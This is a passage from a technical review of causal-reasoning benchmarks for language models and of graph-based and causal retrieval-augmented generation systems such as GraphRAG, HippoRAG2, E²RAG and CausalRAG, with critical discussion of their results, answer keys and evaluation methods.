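| Irrelevant fact: true in the passage, but not a cause or effect of the event in question | 46% | 21% | 16% |
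| Unfounded: adds something the passage neither states nor implies | 29% | 46% | 51% |
| Contradictory: conflicts with the passage or with the question's premise | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Causal reversal: swaps cause and effect | 14% | 15% | 7% |

At Level 1, the model mostly picks distractors that appear in the passage. Asked why a car crashed, for example, a model might answer that the car was on Main Street and ignore the failed brakes. At the higher levels, it mostly picks claims that the passage doesn't support.

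Reversals are rarer than random picking would produce. Gemini 3 Flash swapped cause and effect on only 1% to 3% of all questions, a figure found by multiplying the share of its errors that were reversals by its error rate. A graph that only gave the correct direction of every link could raise its scores by no more than that. To raise them further, the graph would have to help in other ways, such as by leaving out irrelevant facts or tying predictions to mechanisms in the text.

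### A sample question with a doubtful key

Li and colleagues' sample passage is about Cyprus in 1196. Envoys of the emperor Henry VI landed there in April or May. Aimery, the island's ruler, may have taken the title of king around that time, "because" Pope Celestine already called him king in a letter that December. The Level 1 question asks why Aimery took the title in April or May, and the answer marked correct is the Pope's letter.

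METER treats a historian's reason for dating Aimery's new title, introduced by "because", as a cause. But a letter written in December cannot have caused something in the spring. One of the options marked wrong is that the title led the Pope to call Aimery king, which is the sensible reading. A model that chooses this option loses the point and, since it is presumably the "causal reversal" option, also adds to the count of direction errors.

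The Level 2 question is about what would happen if the Pope made the new Catholic prelates share their income with the Greek Orthodox bishops whose property they had seized. According to the key, the prelates would use the payments to pressure the bishops into publicly accepting their authority. Another option is that local people would revolt in support of the bishops. The passage supports neither, so there is little basis for calling one answer correct and the other unfounded.

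We cannot tell from one passage how many keys are wrong, but the filter for guessable pairs may concentrate such mistakes. It discards a pair if even one strong model judges its causal link plausible, and a mislabelled pair often has no plausible link. However, the students chose the keyed answer more than 90% of the time, so most keys must make sense to a careful reader. Looser keys may still explain some of the models' drop at Levels 2 and 3. Showing Gemini 3 Pro a few solved examples raised its Level 3 score from 73.1% to 77.5%, perhaps partly because the examples clarified what sort of answer counts.

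### What happens when someone marks the evidence

To see how models use the passage, Li and colleagues marked by hand the evidence for 500 sampled items and traced how information moved inside small open models. They used a saliency score, which estimates how much one position in the prompt affects another:

I(i, j) = Σ |A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j)|, summed over attention heads

Attention heads carry information between positions in a model. A(i, j) is how much position i draws on position j in one head, and L is the model's error on the question. The score is high when A(i, j) is large and a small change in it would change L.

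In Qwen3-4B, the average score from the evidence to the chosen option at Level 1 was 0.169 for correct answers and 0.125 for wrong ones. At Levels 2 and 3 it was about 0.11, even for correct answers. When the researchers blocked the direct link from the evidence to the options in the first 24 layers, Level 1 accuracy fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, while accuracy at the higher levels hardly changed.

They conclude that the model relies on its own knowledge for the harder questions and underuses the passage. The many unfounded answers fit that conclusion, but blocking one link doesn't remove the evidence. The question comes after the passage in the prompt, so information can still pass from the evidence to the question and then to the options. Deleting the passage would be a cleaner test of how much the answers depend on it.

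In a final experiment, the researchers repeated the marked evidence as a separate part of the prompt. Accuracy rose for all three small models at all three levels, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The average gain was 2.4 points at Level 1, 1.5 at Level 2 and 2.2 at Level 3. The paper reports these as relative increases of 3%, 2.5% and 4.6%.

Errors that reversed cause and effect increased in all nine comparisons. Their total rose from 164 to 238, while all other errors fell from 1,556 to 1,402. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra text draws a model towards options that mention the same events, regardless of causal direction. This result is METER's best argument for causal arrows, because a graph could point to the same evidence and also show its direction. The experiment did not include such a graph.

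People chose this evidence by hand, so it is probably about as well selected as evidence can be, yet it added only about two points overall when the model already had the full paragraph. Better selection would probably add more in an ordinary RAG prompt, which holds thousands of words and many distractors.

### Questions that the text leaves open

Every METER question has a correct option, so a model never has to say that the text does not settle the matter, as it must for some cases in CausalT5k. Geng and colleagues made each CausalT5k case self-contained, with a scenario of 150 to 300 words and a causal claim to judge, and divided the cases into three tiers.

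The 688 cases in Tier 1 test whether a model can tell if the evidence justifies a claim. Some describe sound designs, such as a randomised trial, and others contain a trap, such as a confounder or a sample made up only of survivors. Scoring the two groups separately shows which models reject nearly everything. On a balanced set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. It denied that striking a match had caused it to light because the match also needed oxygen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every invalid claim and accepted 60% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid ones. A causal RAG system could likewise look more careful just by accepting fewer causal claims, so a fair test has to include true ones.

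Tier 2 has 3,218 cases, many of them about intervention. When a case contains a trap, the model should identify the flaw and not endorse the claim. In one case, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates. Wealth is a common cause, since rich countries buy more chocolate and fund more research. GPT-4o acknowledged the common cause but still concluded that "the evidence weakly supports a positive relationship". The two are correlated, but the question was whether eating chocolate produces laureates.

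How often models make this mistake depends heavily on how it is measured. On 1,360 cases with a tempting correlation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet endorsed the false causal claim only 1.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 3.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 17.3%. On a different set of 1,000 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the flaw in 87.2% but gave a final answer that ignored it in 55.2%. Geng and colleagues chose the two sets for different purposes, but the gap between 1.5% and 55.2% is hard to explain by the choice of cases alone.

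Each of the 1,241 cases in Tier 3 is a counterfactual labeled Valid, Invalid or Conditional. Conditional means the answer depends on something the scenario does not specify. In one case, the claim is that the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago.

To judge the claim that Portland would have won six titles if it had drafted Jordan, a model first infers what it can about the underlying facts from the actual history, mainly how good Jordan was. It then changes only which team drafts him and works out the consequences, keeping everything the change would not affect. Jordan would still have his talent in Portland, but he would not have his Chicago teammates and coach, and the scenario doesn't specify who would replace them or who would get injured. The evidence doesn't settle whether Portland would have won six titles,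 so the label is Conditional.

A model that answers "yes" extrapolates from the six titles Jordan's team won, as if the pattern would hold anywhere. This is rung collapse, since the answer rests on an association. The invented hospital example, in which a patient took the drug and died, poses the same problem because the death rates fit both possible answers.

Models also make the opposite error. In one example, Bob pressed a red button and a machine beeped, and the claim is that the machine would not have beeped if Bob had not pressed the button. The label is Valid on any ordinary reading, but GPT-5.2 chose Conditional because the machine might have had a timer.

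On 200 counterfactual cases, GPT-4 Turbo answered 71.5% correctly, GPT-5.2 59.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 56.0% and Claude Haiku 3.5 31.0%. GPT-5.2 hedged unnecessarily in 15% of the cases and made up a mechanism in 5.5%, while Claude Haiku 3.5 made one up in 34%. The newer models were not clearly better, though with 200 cases, each score is uncertain by several percentage points.

Some of CausalT5k's labels are debatable too. In one case, the expected answer is to reject the claim that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, because the scenario doesn't compare what happened with any other policy. All six models tested accepted the claim. A historian could defend that answer, since the claim doesn't call money printing the only cause. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history, although only 437 of the 5,147 cases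 are. Models may be unusually weak on history, or the labels may be unusually strict there.

### Recalling known causes or working out new ones

A model can pass a causal test by remembering that smoking causes cancer. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first presented in 2024, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguished this quick recall, which they call "level-1" reasoning, from the slower deduction of causal knowledge that is new to the model, which they call "level-2". These levels are unrelated to Pearl's. They argued that models of the time were capable only of level-1 reasoning.

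Part of Chi and colleagues' argument is theoretical. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and the order of words in a sentence often differs from the order of cause and effect. They infer that models pick up common causal phrases and go wrong on unfamiliar ones. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because predicting the next word well may require keeping track of what caused what, even when the text mentions the effect first.

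For the experimental part of their argument, the researchers built CausalProbe-2024 from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training cutoffs of the four models they tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the questions. The easy version asks ordinary questions about causes and effects, and the hard version adds invented cause-and-effect pairs as wrong options. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four models, scored 99.1% on COPA, a test whose text dates from before 2011, but 75.8% on the easy version of the new test and 69.2% on the hard one. The smallest model, Llama 2 7B, scored 75.2% on COPA, 61.6% on the easy version and 56.5% on the hard one.

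Novelty is only one possible reason for the drop. The easy and hard questions come from the same articles and are equally new, yet Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6 points lower on the hard ones, so how the questions were written also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model, may also have written some faulty questions.

These results are out of date. The closest current comparison is METER's Level 1, a different test that also tries to rule out memory, by keeping only pairs that strong models do not link without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 93% on it. This is strong evidence that models can do more than recall causes they already know, at least when the passage states the cause.

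Chi and colleagues also tried a remedy. Their system, G²-Reasoner, retrieves related statements from a 16-megabyte store of general knowledge and adds a prompt to keep the model focused on finding the correct causal relationship. The table shows the percentage of hard questions answered correctly.

| Model | No help | Retrieval only | G²-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.5 | 57.5 | 58.2 |
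| Llama 3 8B | 65.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 68.5 | 69.6 |

The full system gained between 0.4 and 2.2 points. Retrieval alone gained at most one point and made Claude 3 Opus slightly worse. According to the abstract, the method "significantly enhances" causal reasoning, but according to the results section, it cannot significantly outperform the baselines. The table supports the second statement. The store is small and holds general facts, so the experiment shows little about retrieving the documents that a causal question is about.

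### Writing the causal graph into the question

Two older tests use artificial questions so that a computer can work out the right answers. Corr2Cause has about 400,000 questions on the direction of causation. CLadder, from 2023, is closer to what causal RAG does because each question describes a causal graph in words and then gives probabilities.

In a typical question of this sort, a husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the clock. The husband sets the alarm 77% of the time. The alarm rings 76% of the time when he sets it and 26% when he doesn't. Asked whether the alarm is more likely to ring than not, a model should calculate 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645 and answer yes.

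Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that GPT-4 got 71.0% of 9,866 newly generated CLadder questions right, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on got 94.7%. But they also trained a random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, certain words and the first two probabilities. It scored 86.8% without any representation of cause and effect. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many of the questions about the effect of a treatment.

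Deleting the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. With all the probabilities removed, the questions can't be answered by calculation, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues think that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the data on the web. Their experiments show that a high score does not require causal reasoning, but not that the models lack it, because a capable reasoner could also notice that two numbers are enough to answer the question. They also cite CounterBench, a similar test on which every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. That result is odd for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, though the prompt required a one-word answer, which may have contributed.

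Whichever explanation is right, CLadder cannot show whether giving a model a causal graph helps, because taking the graph away barely changes the score.

### Matching the evidence to the question

A passage can report a sound causal finding that has no bearing on the user's question. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) tests whether models can detect this, using 49 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same finding, word for word, but different causal claims. The model must classify the finding as favouring the claim, challenging it, leaving it unresolved or addressing a different claim.

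In one pair, researchers study how smart meters affect electricity use. They send reminder letters to randomly chosen households and treat the letters as a nudge to install a meter. This works only if the letters affect electricity use solely through the meters. However, the letters also contain tips for saving energy, and households that could not install a meter still cut their use by 4.6%.

The claim in the first prompt is that the letters work only through the meters and not through the tips. The finding challenges that claim. The claim in the second prompt is that the letters affect electricity use by putting pressure on landlords to renovate. The correct answer there is "wrong target", because the finding gives no information about landlords. A model that bases its answer only on whether the finding is bad for the study will answer "challenges" both times, so a pair counts only if both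 answers are right.

Kong and Li tested three small open models. When they took the option that Qwen2.5-7B rated most likely as its answer, the model got 4 of the 49 pairs right. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations, using 144 separate prompts, got 21 right. Classifiers for the other two models got 21 and 18. These results resemble the finding in *Knowing Before Answering* that a model's activations reflect whether evidence is sufficient better than its answers do.

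So small models represent, to some degree, which causal question a finding addresses. But the classifier missed more than half of the pairs, and the models may not use the pattern it detected when they write an answer. The models also answered without writing out any reasoning, and larger models that reason first may do much better.

Kong and Li ran the same kind of classifier on the output of GTE-large, an embedding model of the kind ordinary RAG uses to rank passages. It got none of the pairs right. Ranking passages is a different task, and 144 examples is a small training set, but the result is consistent with the concern that similarity search cannot distinguish a finding about the right causal question from one about a neighbouring question.

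### What the tests leave out

The tests cover the four parts of causal coherence unevenly.

| Test | Direction | Intermediate steps | Conditions | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METER | Yes, through the reversed options | Only as part of reaching an answer | Little | No |
| CausalT5k | Yes, in the reverse-causation traps | In some counterfactual cases | Yes, through missing information and the Conditional label | Only whether a claim is causal at all |
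| CausalProbe-2024 | Partly, through invented cause-and-effect pairs | No | No | No |
| CLadder | Yes, whether an effect is an increase or a decrease | Yes, in questions on direct and indirect effects | Little | Calculated, but the answer is only yes or no |
| Same Evidence, Different Target | No | Which pathway a finding concerns | Yes, such as the population, outcome and period | No |

None of these five tests requires a model to find the text. G²-Reasoner searches for general knowledge to add to a question, but the question already comes with its context. Researchers use ChronoQA, HolisQA and EpilepsyQA, by contrast, to test systems that retrieve the text.

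The tests are also limited by their format, since models mostly choose an option or a label. This makes scoring easy but doesn't show whether they would write a causally coherent paragraph. CausalT5k goes furthest beyond this format, because it also scores the reasons a model gives for refusing to endorse a claim. Zhao and colleagues say that multiple-choice questions encourage shortcuts, and that tests built from Wikipedia and news reveal little about how models handle clinical records or legal cases. They also want tests with longer causal chains and events that have several causes of different strengths.

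The largest omission from the five tests is causal strength. Zhao and colleagues describe CRAB, a 2023 test in which models rate how much each of several events contributed to an outcome. Models that do very well at picking the cause of an event in a few sentences do much worse on CRAB. In the hospital example, a model could get the direction, the confounder and the patient group right but still wrongly call the drug a cure, and none of the five tests would reliably detect the error.

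## Graphs of entities and events, before causal links are added

A RAG system that uses a causal graph may beat ordinary RAG simply because it uses a graph. To find out what the causal links add, researchers have to compare it with graph RAG whose links carry no causal labels. Non-causal graph RAG beats ordinary RAG on some types of question and loses on others, and early papers overstated its gains.

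### How three graph systems search

GraphRAG, the Microsoft system that Edge and colleagues described, builds and summarizes its graph before anyone asks a question. A language model extracts entities and relationships from each chunk, and the system merges all mentions of an entity into one node. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest, and the model summarizes each community.

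Users can then choose among several search modes, including local and global search. Local search starts from entities that resemble the question and collects their relationships, source chunks and community summaries. Global search uses only the community summaries. The model rates how useful the summaries are for the question and writes its answer from the best material. Microsoft designed global search for questions about a whole collection that no single passage answers, such as what its main themes are.

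LightRAG leaves out the communities. For each question, a model writes two lists of keywords, one for entities and one for relationships. The system looks up the matching nodes and links, adds the nodes one step away, and passes their descriptions to the model along with the source text.

HippoRAG2 makes passages nodes in the graph, alongside phrases extracted from them. It ranks the passages with personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. The algorithm simulates a reader who starts at the nodes that match the question, follows links at random and keeps jumping back to the starting nodes. The passages this reader visits most often rank highest, and the model receives the top five. A passage can therefore rank high because of its links even if its wording is unlike the question's.

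A link in any of these graphs may happen to describe a cause, but the search treats it like any other link.

### Where graphs help and where they don't

*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GraphRAG-Bench, a set of 4,076 questions that other researchers have since used to test the causal system HCG-RAG. Some of the questions cover American clinical guidelines on cancer, which are tightly organised. The rest cover novels written before the 20th century, mostly obscure ones that models are less likely to have memorised.

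The questions have four levels. Fact retrieval needs a fact or two, such as the French region where Mont St Michel lies. Complex reasoning connects several facts, for example to explain how one character's agreement with another relates to people's view of England's rulers. Summarisation gathers scattered facts into one account. Creative generation asks for something new based on the text, such as a scene retold as a newspaper article.

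The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the novels and then for the guidelines, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Accuracy combines matched facts with embedding similarity, like the score that Saouda and colleagues use. The ordinary RAG system here has a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance.

| System | Fact retrieval | Complex reasoning | Summarisation | Creative generation |
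|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG with reranker | 60.9 / 64.7 | 42.9 / 58.6 | 51.3 / 65.8 | 38.3 / 60.6 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 49.3 / 38.6 | 50.9 / 47.0 | 64.4 / 41.9 | 39.1 / 53.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 36.9 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 15.6 | 56.9 / 19.8 | 41.1 / 20.8 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 / 63.3 | 49.1 / 61.3 | 48.9 / 63.1 | 23.8 / 67.9 |
| HippoRAG2 | 60.1 / 66.3 | 53.4 / 62.0 | 64.1 / 63.1 | 48.3 / 68.1 |

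On fact retrieval, graphs help little or make results worse. HippoRAG2 leads ordinary RAG by less than 2 points on the guidelines and trails it slightly on the novels, where GraphRAG's local search is almost 12 points behind. On complex reasoning, HippoRAG2 leads ordinary RAG by 10.5 points on the novels but only 3.3 on the guidelines. On summaries, it gains 12.8 points on the novels and loses 2.7 on the guidelines. Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs excel at complex tasks, which fits the results on the novels better than those on the guidelines. The results differ probably because the guidelines already keep related facts together. For complex questions, ordinary RAG retrieved 86% of the needed evidence from the guidelines and 64% from the novels, so a graph had less to add on the guidelines.

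GraphRAG's very low scores on the guidelines are suspect. When Xiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, the score for global search on complex questions rose from 15.6% to 61.4%. The change of model can hardly explain a 46-point gain, so something probably went wrong in the first run.

HippoRAG2 provides the clearest evidence that a graph can help, because its gain can't come from giving the model more to read. Its prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 900 for ordinary RAG. GraphRAG's local search used about 39,000 tokens per question.

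Retrieving more of the needed evidence isn't enough to produce better answers. On complex questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 88% of the needed evidence, against 70% for HippoRAG2, but its answers scored 38.5%, below ordinary RAG. It also retrieved much more irrelevant text, and the sandbox experiment showed similar harm from distractors. A causal system that beats HippoRAG may therefore have done so by passing less text to the language model.

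The benchmark favours graphs because GPT-4.1 extracted a graph of facts from the text and wrote the questions from chains of linked facts, which are the kind of links that graph systems extract. The paper's claim that graphs work better on large collections also depends on a doubtful row of figures. The paper reports that ordinary RAG falls from 58.6% to 43.2% on complex questions as the collection of novels grows from 56,000 to 1.1 million tokens, while HippoRAG2 stays at about 54%. But all four starting scores for ordinary RAG are identical to its scores on the medical guidelines. In the main comparison it scored 42.9% on the novels, and if that is the right starting point, there was no decline.

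The models are also old and small by current standards. HippoRAG2's average lead over ordinary RAG on the guidelines was 1 point with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 5 points with the 14-billion one. It is unknown whether the lead would keep growing with today's best models or shrink because they can connect the facts without a graph.

### A graph of the question instead of the documents

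*You Don't Need Pre-built Graphs for RAG* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents LogicRAG, a system that builds a small graph from each question instead of from the document collection. A model splits the question into sub-questions and draws an arrow wherever one needs the answer to another. For the question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, the system would first have to find out who the publisher was. The arrows show the order of reasoning, not causes in the world. LogicRAG searches for each sub-question in order and keeps a running summary of what it has found. If a search returns too little, the model can add sub-questions.

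Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that require combining facts from several passages. All systems used GPT-4o-mini, and an LLM judge compared each answer with the reference answer.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, five passages | 53.9% | 45.6% | 23.6% |
| GraphRAG | 45.2% | 43.3% | 23.1% |
| LightRAG | 57.7% | 36.3% | 19.4% |
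| HippoRAG2 | 61.9% | 47.1% | 32.6% |
| LogicRAG | 62.6% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

GraphRAG scores below ordinary RAG on all three sets, and LightRAG does so on two. HippoRAG2 scores above ordinary RAG on all three, by 1.5 to 9 points. LogicRAG scores higher still, but it leads HippoRAG2 by less than a point on HotpotQA, and HippoRAG2 was ahead there on a stricter measure, whether the reference answer appears word for word. Ordinary RAG searched only once in this comparison, so repeated searching may explain part of LogicRAG's gain. Causal systems that break a question into steps could also gain from repeated searching, even if their causal links add nothing.

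### Judges that prefer the first and the longer answer

These two studies compare answers with reference answers. Many earlier claims for graph RAG relied instead on an LLM judge that reads two systems' answers to the same question and picks the better one. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, found two flaws in this method.

The questions used to evaluate GraphRAG and LightRAG often had little to do with the documents. A model wrote them from a description of the collection, which was just the beginning and end of each document joined together. For the first Harry Potter novel, this method produced the question "What quantitative methods can predict box office success from dataset analysis?" More than half of the 150 questions were about minor characters from the opening, such as Mr Dursley. Forty readers rated a sample of the questions on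 whether the book could answer them, and the average was 2.9 out of 5.

The other flaw is that the judges are biased by the order and length of the answers. Zeng and colleagues had LightRAG answer the same questions twice and made the judge compare the two sets, which should produce a tie. Swapping the order of the answers changed the win rates by more than 30 points, in favour of whichever came first. With order controlled, a difference of 25 tokens between answers averaging about 200 produced a gap of more than 50 points in favour of the longer one. Results also varied between runs, with five identical comparisons of ordinary RAG and FastGraphRAG, which ranks a graph's contents with PageRank, giving two wins to each side and one tie.

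In one test, GPT-4o-mini compared two sets of LightRAG's answers and preferred one by 90% to 10%. Four other models made the same kind of mistake. This matters for LightRAG's published results because LightRAG usually writes longer answers than ordinary RAG, and the original evaluation always put LightRAG's answer first.

To correct the first flaw, Zeng and colleagues sampled single entities, single relationships and larger regions from a graph of the documents, and had a model write questions from these and the original text. The forty readers rated these questions 4.4 out of 5. To correct the second, the researchers had the judge score each pair of answers in both orders and allowed ties. The system with the shorter answer rewrote it to match the length of the longer one, and the researchers discarded the 15% of pairs that still differed by more than ten words. They repeated the whole comparison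 25 times.

On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's win rate against ordinary RAG fell from the published 66.7% to 39.1% in the corrected contest, and its win rate against GraphRAG fell from 56.4% to 32.3%. Part of the drop is due to ties, which the original contests did not allow and which usually made up more than 20% of results in the corrected ones. But the ranking also changed, and ordinary RAG now beat LightRAG. Across three collections, FastGraphRAG came first, followed by GraphRAG, ordinary RAG and LightRAG. FastGraphRAG and GraphRAG each beat ordinary RAG by less than 8 percentage points, measured as wins minus losses as a share of all questions. Their advantage generally grew with the size of the collection, and ordinary RAG did worst on questions about a large region of the graph. That is consistent with the results for the novels in GraphRAG-Bench.

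The corrected comparison also has problems. Lengthening short answers may pad them, and may hide a real advantage of systems whose answers contain more content. The judge scores comprehensiveness, relevance, directness and "empowerment" (how well the answer helps a reader understand the topic) without a reference answer, so it could prefer a fluent answer that reverses cause and effect. The new questions come from a graph, which probably favours graph systems, but their gains are still modest. A causal system that does well in such a comparison needs the same controls before anyone credits the result to its causal links.

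### Keeping a character's changing states apart

Merging all mentions of an entity into one node, as GraphRAG does, loses information when the entity changes. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Hermione Granger. Early in the first Harry Potter book she scolds classmates for breaking school rules, but after Harry and Ron save her from a troll, she helps them break the rules. If a user asks how she would react if a friend proposed breaking a rule after the troll incident, a system with a single Hermione node will probably retrieve descriptions of her as rule-abiding, because those make up most of the node's descriptions.

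Their system, E²RAG, keeps two graphs, one of entities and one of events. A model reads each chunk twice, first to list the entities and then to list the events, and writes a one-sentence description of each. The system never merges mentions from different chunks, so Hermione has one node for every chunk in which she appears, each with its own description. The system then links an entity to an event from the same chunk if the entity's name occurs in the event's description. This rule is crude because a description that says only "she" produces no link.

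When a question arrives, a model extracts its entities and events, and the system finds the most similar nodes in both graphs. It then follows the links between the graphs one step, so that it retrieves each version of Hermione along with the events she took part in. If several nodes stand for the same person, the system ranks them by how well their events match the question. The version of Hermione linked to the troll incident should then outrank the others. The model receives the original passages, the selected part of the graph and the descriptions.

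Zhang and colleagues also tried a technique from earlier work, in which a model drafts an answer without seeing any documents and the system searches with both the question and the draft. The draft may be wrong, but it supplies more names and events to match.

To test the system, they wrote ChronoQA. The first version, from June 2025, has 497 questions about nine works of fiction, including *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, *The Phantom of the Opera* and two Harry Potter books. Two strong models generated questions, answers and supporting excerpts from the full text of each story. The instructions called for questions about how a character would behave at a given point, and for questions that test whether a system uses events that have not happened yet. Character consistency is the subject of 229 questions, and 96 are about causal consistency, meaning cause and effect in the plot. The rest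 cover matters such as symbolism, themes and setting.

Three LLM judges scored each answer against the reference from 1 to 10. All systems used GPT-4o-mini. These averages are from the June 2025 version, and the version published at the EACL 2026 conference has different scores.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| E²RAG with a drafted answer, best of four variants | 7.13 |
| LightRAG | 6.88 |
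| GraphRAG, best of three search modes | 6.82 |
| E²RAG without a draft | 6.71 |
| Ordinary RAG | 6.60 |
| LightRAG with a drafted answer, best of four variants | 5.70 |

Without the draft, E²RAG scores below LightRAG. Zhang and colleagues built E²RAG inside LightRAG's code and kept its chunk settings, so the comparison is close to an ablation. It suggests that keeping the states apart does not help on its own. Adding the draft raises E²RAG's score by 0.4 points and lowers LightRAG's by 1.2. They suspect that the extra names in a draft mislead a system that has no events to link them to.

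Another possibility is that the drafts contain facts the model remembers. Sherlock Holmes and Harry Potter are among the best-known fictional characters, and a sample draft about a Holmes story includes lines for Holmes that the model can only have remembered or made up. The comparison doesn't include a score for the model answering from the question alone, which would help check this.

An E²RAG variant with a draft came first in every category, including causal consistency. But its overall lead over LightRAG was a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and it was picked as the best of four variants on the same questions. The judges also saw all the systems' answers together, so the order of the answers may have affected the scores. E²RAG used about 808,000 tokens to process *The Phantom of the Opera*, compared with 456,000 for LightRAG and 1.3 million for GraphRAG.

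### Why order in time is not enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that effects in a story usually follow their causes, so a system that loses track of time also loses track of causes. Other researchers treat time order and causation as nearly the same. *TCC-RAG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves "temporal causal chains" from a graph of dated facts. The system looks for a small set of words in the question, such as "before", "after", "first" and "last", and uses the entity or date attached to them as a reference point for selecting events. This establishes the order of events, but not that one caused another.

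A cause cannot come after its effect, so a system that stores dates can reject some false causal links. In METER's passage about Cyprus, for example, a check on dates would have ruled out the answer marked correct.

Many things happen before an event without causing it, so the order of events is not enough to show causation. In the invented hospital, some patients died after taking the drug, even though the drug lowered the death rate.

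Zhang and colleagues give an example from fiction. During Harry's first Quidditch match, his broom tries to throw him off while Professor Snape stares at him and mutters. The timing suggests that Snape is the culprit, but a later chapter reveals that Professor Quirrell was jinxing the broom and Snape was trying to stop it. The broom would have bucked even if Snape had kept quiet, but a chronological list of events doesn't contain that information unless the text supplies it.

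The order of the text also doesn't reliably match the order of events. A detective story begins with the body and explains the murder at the end, so a system that used a chunk's position as its date would put the death before the quarrel that led to it. A system can't always rely on the latest passage or the earliest, either. The question about the broom concerns an early scene but needs a late chapter, while a question about how Hermione would behave before the troll incident needs the late chapters left out. E²RAG ties each description to its events, which helps with the Hermione question, but it has no special links for "before", "after" or "because".

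Even a perfect record of dates might not improve answers much, because only a small share of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on METER were reversals of cause and effect.

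## CausalRAG: summarising causal paths at question time

E²RAG, LightRAG and the other graph systems search causal links in the same way as any other link. CausalRAG, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2025, also uses a language model to pick out causes and effects from the part of the graph retrieved for each question.

Samarajeewa, De Silva and colleagues (2024) presented a forerunner of CausalRAG, a RAG system that retrieves causal graphs before the main search. Wang and colleagues describe it as relying mostly on a single embedding model. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *From Association to Causation*, group the two systems together because both look for causes and effects in the content of the documents. They also note that this approach requires a language model to build the graph and extra calls to the model for every question.

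### From a document to a causal summary

As in GraphRAG, a language model first turns each document into a graph of entities, concepts and any kind of relationship between them. The extraction method comes from LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The system stores embeddings of the graph to search later.

When a question arrives, the system starts from the k nodes whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It follows the graph's links outward from each of these nodes for s steps and collects the nodes and links it passes.

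CausalRAG then prompts a language model to write a causality report from the collected part of the graph, under fixed headings including the main entities and their roles, the major causal pathways, and the strength of the evidence. Wang and colleagues call the result a causal summary. In a final call, CausalRAG gives the model the summary and the question, and instructs it to write an answer that drops irrelevant material, preserves words such as "may", and says so if the summary doesn't contain the answer.

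As printed in the paper, the prompt for the causality report contains the graph data but not the question. The question affects which nodes the system collects, but the model decides which causal pathways are major without access to it. Neither prompt includes the original passages. Saouda and colleagues pass the source text to the model, whereas CausalRAG's answer comes from a summary of a graph of the text. If the extraction step loses a condition attached to a finding, the later steps can't recover it.

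### The sales example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the system with a marketing paper about selling by email, *Business-to-Business E-Negotiations and Influence Tactics* (Singh, Marinova and Singh, 2020). Jagdip Singh co-wrote both that paper and CausalRAG. The question is how different combinations of influence tactics affect the chance of winning a sales contract.

Ordinary RAG retrieved passages that mentioned the tactics and the contract, but its answer, that different combinations can affect the likelihood of winning, only restated the question. GraphRAG retrieved a community summary that mentioned buyer attention, but its answer gave generic advice about persuasive communication, emotional appeals and logical reasoning. CausalRAG found the chain influence tactics → buyer attention → contract award and answered that the tactics work through the buyer's attention. Wang and colleagues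 marked the first answer wrong, the second partly correct and the third correct.

The chain contains the intermediate step that ordinary RAG missed. But the question was about combinations of tactics, and the chain doesn't distinguish between them. Singh and colleagues studied four tactics. Sharing information and making recommendations persuade buyers on the merits, while promises and assertiveness win their compliance without persuading them. *How to Win More B2B Contracts with Effective E-Sales* (Singh, Marinova and Singh, 2020), a summary for sales managers, reports that using the first two together raised buyer attention by 15% on average, and the last two together raised it by 14%. Mixing a tactic from one pair with a tactic from the other cut attention by 30% and made a contract much less likely. A salesperson who knew only the chain might add a promise to a recommendation and lose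 the sale.

The paper's excerpt of CausalRAG's answer names "Direct Persuasion and Relationship Building" as key combinations, but neither is among the four tactics. Wang and colleagues say the answer specifies which pairs are most effective. The excerpt doesn't support this, though the omitted parts of the answer may be better.

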